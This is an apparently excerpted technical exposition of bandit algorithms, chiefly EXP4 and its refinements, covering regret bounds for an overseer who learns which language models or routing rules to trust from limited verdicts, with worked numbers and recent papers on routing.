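When each action is a whole written answer, K is larger than any number of candidates anyone could run. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion texts that are just two tokens long. The rate that applies is therefore √(TN). Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues explain why no better rate is possible in general. If each candidate recommends an answer that no other candidate would give, the candidates can act as the arms of an ordinary bandit with N arms.

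If each text could have come from only one candidate, EXP4 behaves exactly like EXP3. When the overseer judges a text a that only candidate i could have written, the text's probability in the mixture is wᵢqᵢ(a). EXP4 multiplies the loss ℓ(a) by qᵢ(a) and divides it by this probability, which gives ℓ(a)/wᵢ, the same estimate EXP3 would have made. Every other candidate gets an estimate of zero, so the learner has to try the candidates one by one.

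The candidates don't have to disagree about anything important for this to happen. Two models may give the same medical advice in different words. If neither would ever have produced the other's wording, a verdict on the first model's text tells EXP4 nothing about the second. (Real language models often give each other's texts some probability, and such overlap can lower the regret.)

The size of the candidate class now becomes a serious constraint. Suppose an overseer wants a regret bound of at most 5% of 100,000 rounds. EXP4 can meet this target with up to about 10²⁷ candidates if there are only two possible actions, but with only up to 35 if the actions are whole answers and no two candidates ever give the same one.

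For someone with eight models, little changes. The bound is 1,824, as for EXP3, rather than the 1,290 that EXP4 achieves on four-option questions. But an overseer who doubts those eight models can't add thousands of others and expect the bound to grow only logarithmically, because doubling the number of candidates multiplies it by at least √2. Under Hedge, going from eight candidates to sixteen raises the bound by only 15%.

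### Questions with one correct label

Questions that have a single correct answer are an important exception. In *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification*, Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024) study a learner that gives each example one of K labels and finds out only whether the label was right. They illustrate this with ImageNet, a collection of images with more than 10,000 possible labels. A human rater judges whether the learner's label for an image is correct, but does not supply the correct one.

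Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, had already shown that, in general, such limited feedback raises the error rate by a factor of at most about √K, ignoring logarithms. If some candidate is always right, the factor can be as large as K, again up to logarithms. Erez and colleagues noticed that the lower bound behind the √K allowed the number of correct labels per example to grow in proportion to K, and they asked what happens if each example has only one.

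For a class of N labelling rules, they found that the minimax regret is then

min(N + √T, √(KT ln N)),

up to logarithmic factors. The second expression is EXP4's rate. The first does not contain K at all, and it is the smaller one as long as N is below about √(KT). With 10,000 labels and 100,000 rounds, that means up to about 31,600 rules.

For 1,000 rules and 100,000 rounds, N + √T is about 1,300, while √(TN), the figure for unrelated arms, is 10,000. Neither is a bound, since both leave out constants and logarithms, but the difference is large. The N in the first expression amounts to about one wrong answer per rule and does not grow with the number of rounds, so over a long enough series, the learner does about as well as if it had seen the correct label every time.

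The improvement is possible because when the learner picks the correct label, the feedback also reveals that every other label was wrong. The benefit appears in the variance step of EXP4's proof. Subtracting 1 from every loss gives the correct label a loss of −1 and every other label a loss of 0. This changes the total loss of the learner and of every policy by the same amount, so the regret stays the same. The estimated losses are then zero unless the learner picks the correct label, so only that label contributes to the expected square. Its contribution is at most 1, whereas all K labels together could contribute as much as K.

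Unmodified EXP4 cannot use these shifted losses, because its proof relies on an inequality for exp(−x) that holds only when x is not negative. If the learner picks a correct label that had a probability of 0.001, the estimated loss is −1,000. The original EXP4 had the same problem with rewards and solved it by choosing some actions at random. Erez and colleagues instead add a penalty, known as a log barrier, to the rule that sets the weights. The penalty grows without limit as any candidate's weight approaches zero. It keeps the weights stable despite the large estimates, but it also adds N to the regret.

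A matching lower bound, of order min(N + √T, √(KT)), also holds, even if the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution and each has one fixed correct label. So for large classes, K matters as much as it does in the general problem.

An overseer can use this result even if the examples come in the worst possible order and no rule is always right. It also holds if each example has a few correct labels, as long as their number does not grow with K. With up to s correct labels, the first expression becomes N + √(sT). Two other conditions are more restrictive. The verdict must be simply right or wrong, and each candidate must give one definite label per example. A language model that samples its answers meets the second condition only if the overseer fixes its random choices in advance.

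A mathematics problem with a numerical answer fits well if the overseer checks only the final number, because two solutions with different wording but the same result then count as the same label. Finding the one line of a program that causes a crash is similar. For summaries, letters and advice, √(sT) is no improvement, because the number of acceptable texts grows along with the number of possible ones. The exception therefore covers tasks on which an overseer can reduce a long answer to a short one that is easy to check, and excludes much of what people ask language models to write.

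### Christiano's two hopes

AI alignment researchers discussed the problem of large answer spaces years before the 2025 lower bound. Paul Christiano had proposed iterated amplification, which trains a model with the help of an overseer made up of many calls to the model itself. Zhu (2018) tried to clear up common confusions about the proposal in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. LessWrong's list *Research Agendas* dates the post to 1 July 2018. The exchange about EXP4 took place in the post's comments.

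A commenter looked up a regret bound for bandits, 2√(d log(d) T), and asked what d stood for in Christiano's proposal. If d was the number of hypotheses the model had to compete with, it was exponentially large, and the overseer would have to judge exponentially many answers before the bound became useful.

Christiano replied that the two d's measure different things. The one inside the logarithm is the size of the class, which can be exponential without raising the regret bound much. The other measures how hard it is to explore. He said this is roughly the number of options a learner must try at random before it is sure to get a useful signal. He wrote that EXP4 is "the simplest algorithm that pulls those two parameters apart", though obviously not a good one for his purposes.

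This reading of the bound is correct, but it wasn't enough for his proposal. A class with one candidate for every setting of a thousand on-off switches has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ members. The logarithm of that number is only 693, so Hedge's regret bound would be about 5,900 over 100,000 rounds. However, if every member writes a different answer and the overseer judges only one per round, the learner needs on the order of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rounds. Christiano noted that the number of possible outputs is an upper limit on the difficulty of exploration, but there are too many possible written answers for that limit to be useful.

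He had two hopes for avoiding exponential time. The first was to combine trial and error with imitation. If an expert shows the model a good answer in each round, the model does not have to find one by chance, and the difficulty should depend on how well it imitates the expert rather than on how many answers exist. In his proposal, the amplified overseer can supply these demonstrations.

A demonstration is far more informative than a verdict when good answers are rare. With 10,000 labels and one correct one, a random guess is right once in 10,000 times on average, while a single demonstration reveals the label. Prompts with many acceptable answers are harder, because a demonstration shows only one of them and leaves open whether other answers are good. Kasiviswanathan, Ma, Srebro and their coauthors study this case in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025). Earlier work assumed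 that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a limited class. They propose to assume this only of the rule that determines which answers are correct. This would suit an overseer built from many calls to a model, whose policy may be too complicated to belong to any limited class. But the demonstrator still has to be optimal or very good, so the approach does not help an overseer who can recognise a good answer but can't produce one.

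Christiano's second hope was that exploration is often manageable in practice. Many reinforcement learning problems have huge domains, and algorithms still work on them, for reasons he called complicated. He did not think he needed to prove this, because developers would be able to see whether training was working. This is a reasonable answer to whether a method will learn at all, but it gives an overseer no regret bound. The lower bounds show that no such bound can hold for large classes and large answer spaces without further assumptions.

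An overseer who only wants to compete with eight models doesn't have to rely on either hope, because EXP3's bound does not depend on the number of possible answers.

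## How overlap between candidates lowers the regret

When no two candidates could have written the same text, EXP4's regret bound is no better than EXP3's √(2TN ln N). If all the candidates are identical, the expected regret is zero whichever one the learner follows. Language models tuned from the same base lie between these extremes.

### The effective number of actions

McMahan and Streeter measure the overlap between candidates by the effective number of actions, the sum of highest probabilities from the variance step of EXP4's proof:

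S = Σₐ maxᵢ qᵢ(a).

S is at least 1, because the highest probability for each answer is at least the first candidate's, and the first candidate's probabilities add up to 1. S is at most K. It is also at most N, because the highest probability for each answer is no larger than the sum of all N candidates' probabilities for that answer. If each candidate recommends a single answer, S is the number of different answers they recommend.

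With S in place of K, EXP4's bound is √(2TS ln N). McMahan and Streeter give an example with 10,000 advertisements and 1,000 candidates, where the candidates agree so often that S is only 20. Over 100,000 rounds, EXP4's bound is about 5,300, against 37,169 for EXP3. EXP4's bound stays the same even if every round brings an entirely new set of advertisements. Knowing what the candidates recommend therefore helps the learner only by showing which of them a verdict applies to.

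McMahan and Streeter also ran an experiment on real Google searches for a camera, the Canon 40D. The candidates were 90 models that predicted which advertisement a user would click. Of the 3,567 advertisements, Google had shown at most 11 for any one search, so S was at most 11. Over 19,713 rounds, the best candidate got a click about 65% of the time. EXP3 fell short of this by 14 percentage points. The original EXP4 fell short by 58 points, because its recommended settings made it choose at random from all 3,567 advertisements. Their own algorithm, NEXP, explores only advertisements that some candidate recommends, and it fell short by about 5 points.

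The bound is loose when the candidates are very similar, because S never drops below 1. Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Information-Theoretic Regret Bounds for Bandits with Fixed Expert Advice* that the bound can therefore never be smaller than √(2T ln N). For two candidates, S is 1 plus their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. If this distance is 0.001, the candidates' losses differ by at most 0.001 per round, so the regret over 100,000 rounds cannot exceed 100 even if the learner always follows the worse one. But the bound is still about 373, compared with 527 for two candidates that never give the same answer.

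They first tried replacing the highest probability that any candidate gives each answer with the difference between the highest and the lowest. This works for two candidates but can fail for more than two. Suppose there are 101 answers and 101 candidates, and each candidate leaves out a different answer and chooses evenly among the other 100. Any two candidates are nearly identical, and S is 1.01. But every answer has one candidate that never gives it, so the lowest probability is always zero and subtracting it changes nothing.

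### Policy set capacity

A year later, *Information Capacity Regret Bounds for Bandits with Mediator Feedback* (Eldowa, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) gave a measure that handles such cases. Under mediator feedback, the learner chooses a candidate, the candidate's distribution produces an answer, and the learner sees both the answer and its loss. The answer is the mediator because it comes between the chosen candidate and the loss. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy takes a series of actions and the learner sees the whole series and its total reward. A language model that writes an answer token by token fits this description.

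Suppose someone picks a candidate at random and shows only its answer. The answer reveals a lot about which candidate was picked if the candidates are very different, and nothing if they are identical. Engineers measure the capacity of a noisy communication channel in the same way, by how much the received signal reveals about the message. Here the candidate is the message and the answer is the signal.

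The policy set capacity, C, is the largest amount that the answer can reveal, over all ways of weighting the candidates. The usual measure of information is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but Eldowa and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(q ‖ p) = Σₐ (q(a) − p(a))² / p(a).

If the candidates have weights wᵢ and p is their weighted mixture, then

C = the supremum over all weights of Σᵢ wᵢ χ²(qᵢ ‖ p).

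C is zero when all candidates are identical, and it never exceeds S − 1. For the 101 candidates that each leave out one answer, C is 0.01.

Chi-squared divergence appears because of a small change to the variance step in EXP4's proof. Subtracting the same number from every candidate's estimated loss doesn't affect the weights, so we can subtract the loss the learner received. Candidate i's estimate is then (qᵢ(a)/p(a) − 1)·ℓ(a), which is zero if the candidate gave the answer the same probability as the mixture. The weighted average of the squared estimates has an expected value of at most Σᵢ wᵢ χ²(qᵢ ‖ p), and therefore at most C. In the worked round with four candidates and three answers, the subtraction lowers this expected value from 2.4 to 1.4 if every answer has a loss of 1. The shifted estimates can be negative but never fall below −1, so the proof still works for learning rates of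 at most 1, but with an extra factor of e ≈ 2.72.

The resulting bound on the expected regret is

2 · max(√(eCT ln N), ln N).

For the 101 candidates and 100,000 rounds, the new bound is about 224, while the older bound, √(2TS ln N), is 966. If the candidates are identical, only the ln N term remains in the new bound. Because the new bound has a larger constant, it is smaller than the older one only if C is below about 0.18 times S. The older bound is still better for candidates that differ a lot.

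This version assumes that each candidate has the same distribution in every round, which is not true of language models that answer different prompts. If the capacity in round t is Cₜ, Eldowa and colleagues bound the regret by

2√(e ln N · Σₜ Cₜ) + ln N + √(eJ ln N),

where J is a known upper limit on the capacity in any round. Rounds in which the candidates agree add nothing to the sum. Suppose eight models have identical distributions on 99% of 100,000 four-option questions and may disagree completely on the rest. The bound is then about 267. The best earlier bound for changing advice, √(2 ln N · Σₜ Sₜ), gives 654.

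To run this version, the learner has to compute Σᵢ wᵢ χ²(qᵢ ‖ p) after each round. This requires summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible for long texts. With a fixed learning rate η of at most 1, the learner doesn't need this sum, and the same proof gives a bound of (ln N)/η + (eη/2)·Σₜ Cₜ. But choosing η well requires a good guess of the total capacity, Σₜ Cₜ.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues improved the rate to √(Σₜ Cₜ · (1 + ln(N/max(C̄, 1)))), where C̄ is the average capacity per round. This rate keeps the benefit of overlap and also has the smaller logarithm found in the best worst-case rate. The leading constant in their theorem is about 103, so the improvement has little practical use at the scale of these examples.

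The regret can also be much lower if one candidate is clearly the best. Eldowa and colleagues show that EXP4 with a suitable schedule of learning rates has a regret of order C · ln T · ln(NT)/Δ if that candidate's expected loss is lower than every other candidate's by at least Δ in each round. For a fixed Δ, this grows far more slowly than √T. The same schedule guarantees a regret of order √(CT ln T ln N) even if no such candidate exists.

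### How much overlap can help

Eldowa and colleagues prove that for any two candidates and a long enough series of rounds, some losses give every learner a regret of at least √(CT)/(13√2). Under these losses, an answer's loss depends on which candidate is more likely to give it. Answers that both give equally often are bad half the time, so the learner can't tell from verdicts on them which candidate is better. When the candidates are similar, most answers are of this kind, and the learner takes a long time to find the better candidate. But following the wrong one also adds less loss per round, and on balance the regret falls with √C.

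For larger classes, they have matching results only for particular families of candidates. One family resembles an exam with ten two-option questions, where each of the 1,024 possible answer sheets is a candidate. In each round, the learner hands in a sheet, and the overseer marks one question chosen at random. This amounts to playing ten two-armed bandits at once while seeing the result of only one. The capacity is 1, but the regret is at least of order √(CT ln N / ln(C + 1)), so the bound has to depend on ln N to some extent.

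All of these gains require the learner to see which answer received the verdict. Eldowa and colleagues show that the gains can disappear if the learner sees only the chosen candidate's expected loss, averaged over all the answers it might have given, even though averaging removes the randomness of the draw. Their example has N answers and N candidates. Each candidate gives its own designated answer with probability ε and otherwise picks one of the N answers uniformly at random. The capacity is ε²(N − 1). With mediator feedback, the best possible regret is of order ε√(NT), up to a logarithmic factor. With expected losses only, it is of order √(NT), again up to a logarithmic factor, and making ε smaller does not help if the series is long enough.

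To see why, suppose ε is 0.1 and one answer has a loss 0.1 lower than the rest. A learner that sees individual answers must detect a difference of 0.1. But the candidates' expected losses differ by only 0.01, and random changes that affect all the answers in a round can easily hide that smaller difference.

Similar losses don't help either if the candidates' answers never coincide. *Leveraging Similarities in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Eldowa, Rahier and colleagues, 2026) studies arms whose losses are guaranteed to be close to each other in every round. It proves that a learner that sees one loss per round can still be forced into regret of order √(NT) against N such arms over T rounds, if the losses can differ by more than about 0.22√(N/T). For eight models and 100,000 prompts, this threshold is about 0.002. The learner can't separate how hard the round was for every arm from how well the chosen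 arm did relative to the others, because each loss combines the two.

The models in the previous section that gave the same medical advice in different words may have almost equal losses on every prompt, but the learner can't use that fact if the overseer judges only one answer per prompt. Judging two answers to the same prompt lets the learner use it, because the difference between their losses doesn't depend on how hard the prompt was. The 2026 paper gives algorithms that choose two arms for the overseer to judge each round, and their regret bounds replace the number of arms with a smaller effective number. The second arm's loss also counts toward the regret.

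### Models tuned from one base

Language models can compute the probabilities that EXP4 needs, but how much this helps depends on how similar the candidates are over a whole answer. Eldowa and colleagues do not discuss language models, so the calculation below is derived from their inequalities and is not their own result.

The affinity of two distributions is Σₐ √(q₁(a)q₂(a)). It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no answer in common. The squared Hellinger distance, H², is 1 minus the affinity. The capacity of two candidates lies between H² and 2H².

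Suppose two models have a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001 at every token, whatever text came before. For example, where one model is evenly split between two words, the other might give them 54.5% and 45.5%. The affinities of successive tokens then multiply, so over 500 tokens the affinity is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61. With a distance of 0.01 per token, which corresponds to 64% and 36% in the same example, the affinity falls to 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007.

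The next table shows how this affects the regret bound for two models and 100,000 rounds. The bound is the smaller of √(2TS ln N) and the capacity bound, calculated using the fact that the total variation distance is at most √(1 − affinity²). Without any overlap, the bound is 527.

| Length of answer | Affinity at 0.001 per token | Regret bound | Affinity at 0.01 per token | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
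| 1 token | 0.999 | 39 | 0.99 | 123 |
| 50 tokens | 0.95 | 271 | 0.61 | 499 |
| 500 tokens | 0.61 | 499 | 0.007 | 527 |
| 5,000 tokens | 0.007 | 527 | practically 0 | 527 |

Overlap reduces the bound by more than 90% for one-token answers at the smaller distance, but by only about 5% for 500-token answers, even with an affinity of 0.61.

The weight updates show the same effect. Suppose both models have a weight of 1/2, the learner draws a 500-token answer from the first model, and the overseer gives it a loss of 1. If the distance between the models is 0.001 per token, the first model's probability for the text is typically about eight times the second's. EXP4 then assigns estimated losses of about 1.8 and 0.2, so it also penalizes the second model slightly. At 0.01 per token, the ratio is typically in the hundreds of millions, and the estimated losses are 2 and practically 0, as they would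 be under EXP3.

When the per-token distances are small, the affinity is roughly exp(−sum), where the sum is taken over the answer. A sum of 0.05 cuts the bound for two models by about half, while a sum of 0.5 hardly lowers it. Once the sum reaches about 5, EXP4 is in effect EXP3 with one arm per candidate. The learner can therefore learn about several models from one verdict if the answers are short, if tuning changed the models very little, or if it changed only a few tokens in each answer. For example, two models that differ by 0.01 at each of five tokens and agree exactly at the other 495 have a sum of 0.05.

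Larger classes may also contain groups of near-duplicates, such as successive checkpoints from the same training run. If eight models form two such groups, S is about 2 and the bound is about 912 instead of 1,824. An overseer can check for such groups beforehand by sampling answers from one model and averaging √(q₂(a)/q₁(a)) to estimate its affinity with another. The estimate becomes unreliable when the affinity is very low.

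How the models generate text also affects their overlap. If two models always pick the most likely next token, then on any given prompt they either give the same answer or have no overlap. If a model samples with a cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens, a single word can give a whole text zero probability under that model. If the overseer judges only a short final answer after a long chain of reasoning, token probabilities don't directly give the probability of that answer, because it requires adding up the probabilities of all the chains of reasoning that lead to it.

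For long answers, then, an algorithm loses little by learning about each model separately. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) describes one such algorithm, LimBanFeed, which treats language models as experts and receives a reward only for the model that answered the prompt. It uses confidence bounds on each model's reward to select the past answers most worth judging.

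### Smoothed comparators

Another way to get overlap is to make the candidates' recommendations less precise. Krishnamurthy, Langford and colleagues (2019) do this in *Contextual Bandits with Continuous Actions* for actions that are numbers between 0 and 1, such as a price or a dose. There are infinitely many such actions, so a bound that grows with K is useless. They compare the learner with a policy that, instead of recommending exactly a, draws an action uniformly from the interval between a − h and a + h, cut off at 0 and 1. The number h is called the bandwidth.

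A smoothed policy has density at most 1/h, so the continuous version of S is also at most 1/h. The best possible rate for the regret against the smoothed policies is √((T/h) ln N), without any assumption about how losses vary between neighboring actions.

The drawback of smoothing is a weaker benchmark. In one of their examples, action a has an expected loss of 0.25 + 1.5·|a − 0.5|, which is lowest at 0.5, except for a single action somewhere in the interval with a loss of 0.1. No algorithm can find that action in a finite number of rounds, so regret against the best action must grow in proportion to T. The isolated action doesn't affect the smoothed losses, so the best smoothed policy is centered on 0.5 and has an average loss of 0.25 + 0.75h.

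The next table applies √(2TS ln N) to this example with 1,000 candidates, one of which always recommends 0.5, and 100,000 rounds.

| Bandwidth h | Average loss of that candidate after smoothing | Regret bound per round | Guaranteed average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.258 | 0.118 | 0.375 |
| 0.04 | 0.280 | 0.059 | 0.339 |
| 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.037 | 0.362 |

A narrower bandwidth makes the benchmark stronger but the regret bound larger. The best choice depends on the losses, which the learner doesn't know beforehand. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give an algorithm that works for all bandwidths at once, but its regret is of order √T/h instead of √(T/h), and they prove that no such algorithm can avoid this increase.

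Smoothing works well here because nearby numbers often have similar losses. Text has no equally simple measure of nearness. Eight tuned models could be made to overlap by having each pass a random 90% of prompts to their common base model. S would then be at most 0.9 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7, and the regret bound over 100,000 rounds would fall from 1,824 to about 841. But if the base model has an average loss of 0.4 and the best tuned model 0.2, the best smoothed candidate has a loss of 0.38, so the guaranteed average loss would rise from about 0.22 to about 0.39. A useful smoothing method for text would have to replace each answer with a random one of about the same quality, for example by having a single model paraphrase every candidate's answer. The paraphrases of different candidates' answers would still need to overlap, and over hundreds of tokens they would have the same problem as the original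 models.

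## Competing with many routing rules over a few models

The logarithm in EXP4's regret bound is useful when many candidates choose among a few actions. This is the case when the learner chooses which model should write an answer, rather than choosing the long answer itself. Suppose the learner sends each prompt to one of M = 8 models, so that it has only eight actions however long the answers are. The candidates are now routing rules, each of which assigns every prompt to a model. For example, one rule might send programming questions to the third model and everything else to the first.

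With N = 1,000,000 rules, M = 8 models and T = 100,000 rounds, EXP4's regret bound, √(2TM ln N), is about 4,700, or 4.7% of the number of rounds. Doubling the number of rules raises the bound by only about 120.

If the rules split evenly among the models on a prompt, one verdict applies to 125,000 of them. The learner runs only the model it picks, and it needs no token probabilities because a rule's advice is the name of a model.

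Choosing one model for all prompts means competing with only eight constant rules, for which the regret bound is 1,824. Suppose the best single model has an average loss of 0.20 and the best of the million rules has 0.12. The average loss is then guaranteed to be at most about 0.218 with the constant rules and 0.167 with the larger class. The larger class adds 0.029 per round to the regret bound, so it improves the guarantee only if the best rule's average loss is lower than the best single model's by more than that. Over a million rounds, the required difference falls to 0.009.

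### Routing between embedding models

*Policy Regret for Embedding Model Routing* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2026) studies routing for search and recommendation. An embedding model turns a query and each item in a catalogue into vectors, and it tends to recommend items whose vectors are similar to the query's. In each round, a query arrives, possibly chosen by an adversary. The learner picks one of M models, the model draws one item from its recommendation distribution, and the learner sees that item and a noisy reward. The learner never sees the distributions or what the other models would have recommended.

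By "policy regret" they mean regret against a class of routing policies, on the queries that actually arrived. (Other work uses the same term for a measure that also counts how the environment would have reacted to different choices.)

They argue that the best single model is the wrong benchmark because no model is best for every query. Their evidence comes from 97,345 difficult Amazon shopping queries and eight embedding models. Always using the best single model earns 0.035 less reward per query, on a scale from 0 to 1, than using the best model for each query. On queries that contain a negation, such as "without", the gap is 0.134.

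They also object on theoretical grounds to using the best single model as the benchmark. Even a learner that sees all the models' recommendations can be forced into a regret of order √(MT / log d) against that model, where d is the number of coordinates in an item's vector. EXP3 nearly achieves this without using any information about how the models work. This makes the benchmark uninteresting for algorithm design, but a user has a better reason to object to it, which is the reward lost per query. For the whole set of queries, the possible gain is modest. With about 100,000 rounds, a perfect rule in a class of a million would gain 0.035 per query and add 0.029 to the regret bound.

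The opposite extreme is to compete with the best model for each prompt. If all T prompts are different, there are 8ᵀ ways to assign them to eight models, so ln N is T ln 8. EXP4's bound is then 5.8T, which is too large to guarantee anything for any T. A useful class must lie between these extremes, with rules that treat similar prompts alike.

Dai and colleagues propose the log-quadratic class, in which a rule sends query q to model m with probability proportional to exp(qᵀWₘq), where Wₘ is a symmetric matrix. They derive this form from embedding models, in which the reward for an item is roughly linear in the query's coordinates and in the item's. The average item that a model recommends is also roughly linear in the query, so the model's average reward contains products of pairs of query coordinates. The approximation gets worse if a model strongly favors its top few items. A simpler log-linear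 rule, with scores of the form θₘᵀq, cannot represent such products.

The next table gives the reward that the best rule in each class loses per query, compared with the best model for each query.

| Queries | Number | Best single model | Log-linear | Log-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97,345 | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| With negations | 2,899 | 0.134 | 0.054 | 0.011 |
| Long natural-language queries | 169 | 0.110 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

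These figures come from fitting each class offline and averaging over the same queries used to choose the best rule. Each query has 768 coordinates, so even a log-linear rule can fit almost any assignment of 169 queries to models. A log-quadratic rule for eight models has about 2.4 million free parameters, more than enough to do the same for all 97,345 queries. The experiment therefore shows that the class contains good rules for these queries, but it is weak evidence that a learner could find a rule that works on new ones.

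### The dependence between advice and losses

Dai and colleagues point out that the standard model of bandits with expert advice requires the advice and the losses in each round to be independent, given the earlier rounds. Routing violates this condition because both depend on the prompt. For example, if a rule sends all the hardest prompts to one model, that model's losses are high exactly when the rule recommends it.

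They note that EXP3's bound still holds. EXP4's bound also holds, because the proof given earlier treats each round's advice and losses as fixed and averages only over the learner's random draw. But the losses' dependence on the prompt rules out some algorithms designed for independently drawn prompts with changing losses. The proofs for those algorithms analyze the whole series as if the same prompt had arrived in every round, which works only if the losses don't depend on the prompt.

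### A bound for the log-quadratic class

Dai and colleagues propose Hypentropy Policy Gradient (HPG), an algorithm that adjusts one rule instead of weighting many. It draws a model according to its current matrices and receives a reward r. If the drawn model had probability π, HPG moves that model's matrix in the direction r(1 − π)qqᵀ, which raises the model's score for this query and similar ones. It lowers the other models' scores in proportion to their probabilities. A hyperbolic entropy penalty and a limit on the size of the eigenvalues favor low-rank matrices.

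The analysis assumes that each embedding model works in a space with only s dimensions, where s is far smaller than d, the number of query coordinates. This low rank gives HPG a bound of order s√(MT log d), compared with order d√(MT log T) for an ordinary policy gradient method. With s = 10, d = 768, M = 8 models and T = 100,000 rounds, HPG's bound is about 23,000, ignoring constants. HPG doesn't need to know s in advance.

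However, the bound limits only the linearized regret, which replaces the difference in loss between the learner's rule and the best one with an estimate based on the slope at the learner's current parameters. This estimate can be far too low. Suppose one of two models earns a reward of 1 on a query and the other earns 0. The learner picks the good model with probability 0.001, and the best rule picks it with probability 0.999. The learner's actual regret in that round is 0.998, but its linearized regret is only 0.014, because the slope is close to zero at such extreme probabilities. Dai and colleagues leave open whether HPG also has low regret in the ordinary sense. The theorem therefore does not yet give an overseer a guarantee about losses, while EXP4's bound does, but only for a finite list of rules.

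### Predicting each model's reward

Other recent work on routing competes with the best model for each prompt by assuming that rewards follow a known form. In *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing*, Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) assume for their main bounds that each language model's expected reward is a linear function of the prompt's d coordinates. Standard methods then have regret of order √(dMT log(T/d)). With d = 768, eight models and 100,000 rounds, that is about 54,700, ignoring constants, so competing with this stronger benchmark requires much more data.

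They reduce this by training a predictor on old performance data and using its predictions as substitute rewards for models that didn't answer. If the learner gets predictions for all seven other models, the main term falls by a factor of √8, to about 19,300. The predictor's errors add a second term. The theorem assumes these errors consist of a constant bias for each model, which the algorithm estimates and removes, plus noise that averages to zero on every prompt. A predictor that overrates a model on legal questions and underrates it on programming violates this assumption. As a safeguard, a second algorithm treats learning with and without the predictions as two experts, and its regret is of the same order as that of the better expert.

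In *Neural Bandit Based Optimal LLM Selection for a Pipeline of Subtasks*, Atalar, Zhang and Joe-Wong (2025) choose a language model for each step of a longer task, such as summarizing a medical report, checking the summary and making a diagnosis. The best model for one step can depend on the other steps. For example, among seven models, a specialized medical model was the most accurate at diagnosis without a summary (42%), while a Llama model was the most accurate with one (43%). Their algorithm trains a neural network for each pair of step and model, and they claim a regret of order √T against the best sequence of models for each prompt.

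EXP4 would treat each sequence of models in such a task as one action. With three steps and seven models there are 343 sequences, and the bound for a million rules rises to about 30,800. Routing keeps the number of actions small only if the learner makes few choices per verdict.

### How to count a class

If b bits are enough to describe any rule in a class, the class contains at most 2ᵇ rules, so ln N is at most 0.69b. With eight models, each additional bit adds about 4,400 to the number of verdicts needed to bring EXP4's regret bound down to 5% of rounds.

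The next table applies this bound to several classes of rules for routing among eight models. It assumes 16 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The third column shows when the bound first falls below T, the largest possible regret.

| Class | ln N | Verdicts before the bound says anything | Verdicts for 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight constant rules | 2.1 | 33 | 13,300 |
| A million rules | 13.8 | 221 | 88,400 |
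| One fixed language model with any 20-token instruction | 216 | 3,500 | 1.4 million |
| Log-linear rules with 768 coordinates | 68,000 | 1.1 million | 440 million |
| Log-quadratic rules with 768 coordinates | 26 million | 420 million | 170 billion |
| Every setting of a model with 7 billion parameters | 78 billion | 1.2 trillion | 500 trillion |

Even with only two actions, the bound for the last class is vacuous until about 3 × 10¹¹ verdicts. Bandit feedback is not the main reason, because Hedge's bound under full information would still be vacuous until about 4 × 10¹⁰ rounds.

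The third row shows what a short description can do. A language model that reads the prompt and a 20-token instruction may apply a sophisticated routing rule. But its parameters are fixed before the first round, so only the instruction counts toward the size of the class. The same holds for small changes to a fixed model: an overseer has to count only the bits of the change. (Unequal starting weights can favor the shorter descriptions within such a class.)

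Counting bits can also exaggerate the size of a class, because many parameter settings give nearly the same rule. A finite cover is a finite set of rules such that every rule in the class is close to at least one of them. If each rule agrees with some member of the cover on all but 1% of the prompts, a learner's regret against the whole class is at most 0.01T more than its regret against the cover.

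It is hard to know in advance whether two rules will agree on future prompts. Suppose each rule sends a prompt to one model if its difficulty score, a number between 0 and 1, is above some threshold, and to another model otherwise. For each prompt, an adversary can choose a score in the middle of the range where the correct threshold might still lie, then make the learner's more likely choice wrong. The learner's expected loss is then at least T/2, although some threshold is right every time. If the overseer allows only 1,000 thresholds, EXP4's regret bound is 1,662 whatever the adversary does, but the best of those thresholds may be much worse than the best possible threshold.

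Beygelzimer and colleagues build a cover from the prompts themselves when the prompts are drawn independently. Their method works for two actions and any class of rules with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of prompts that the rules can divide between the two actions in every possible way. Rules that use the sign of a weighted sum of ten features have a VC dimension of at most 10. The learner first acts at random for a while. It then groups the rules that agreed on every one of those prompts, keeps one rule from each group, and runs EXP4.P on the rules it kept. One rule can represent its group because two rules that agreed on thousands of random prompts will rarely disagree later.

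If the VC dimension is d, the regret is at most

9√(2T(d ln(eT/d) + ln(2/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, this is 42% of rounds after 100,000 rounds and 5% after ten million. The parameters may have unlimited precision.

### Finding a good rule without listing them all

EXP4 keeps a weight for every rule and has to look up every rule's choice in each round. A computer can do this for a million simple rules, but not for the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token instructions, or for the cover in the ten-million-round example, which may contain about 5 × 10⁴¹ rules. Consulting only a sample of the rules in each round doesn't solve the problem either. *Multiarmed Bandits With Limited Expert Advice* (Kale, 2013) gives a regret bound for such a learner, but if it consults 1,000 of a million rules in each round, the bound is about 149,000 for 100,000 rounds.

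Some classes have a structure that makes the weights easy to compute. For example, there are about 10¹⁸ rules that assign one of eight models to each of 20 topics, and EXP4's bound for this class is about 8,200. A rule's total estimated loss is a sum over topics, so its weight is a product with one factor for each topic. Running EXP4 on the whole class is therefore the same as running a separate copy of EXP3 for each topic, all with the same learning rate, and the learner stores only 160 numbers.

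Without such structure, a learner can use an optimization oracle, a procedure that takes a list of past prompts with estimated losses for every model and returns the rule with the lowest total estimated loss. Finding that rule is an ordinary supervised learning problem. Training a neural network only approximates the oracle, since it may not find the best rule.

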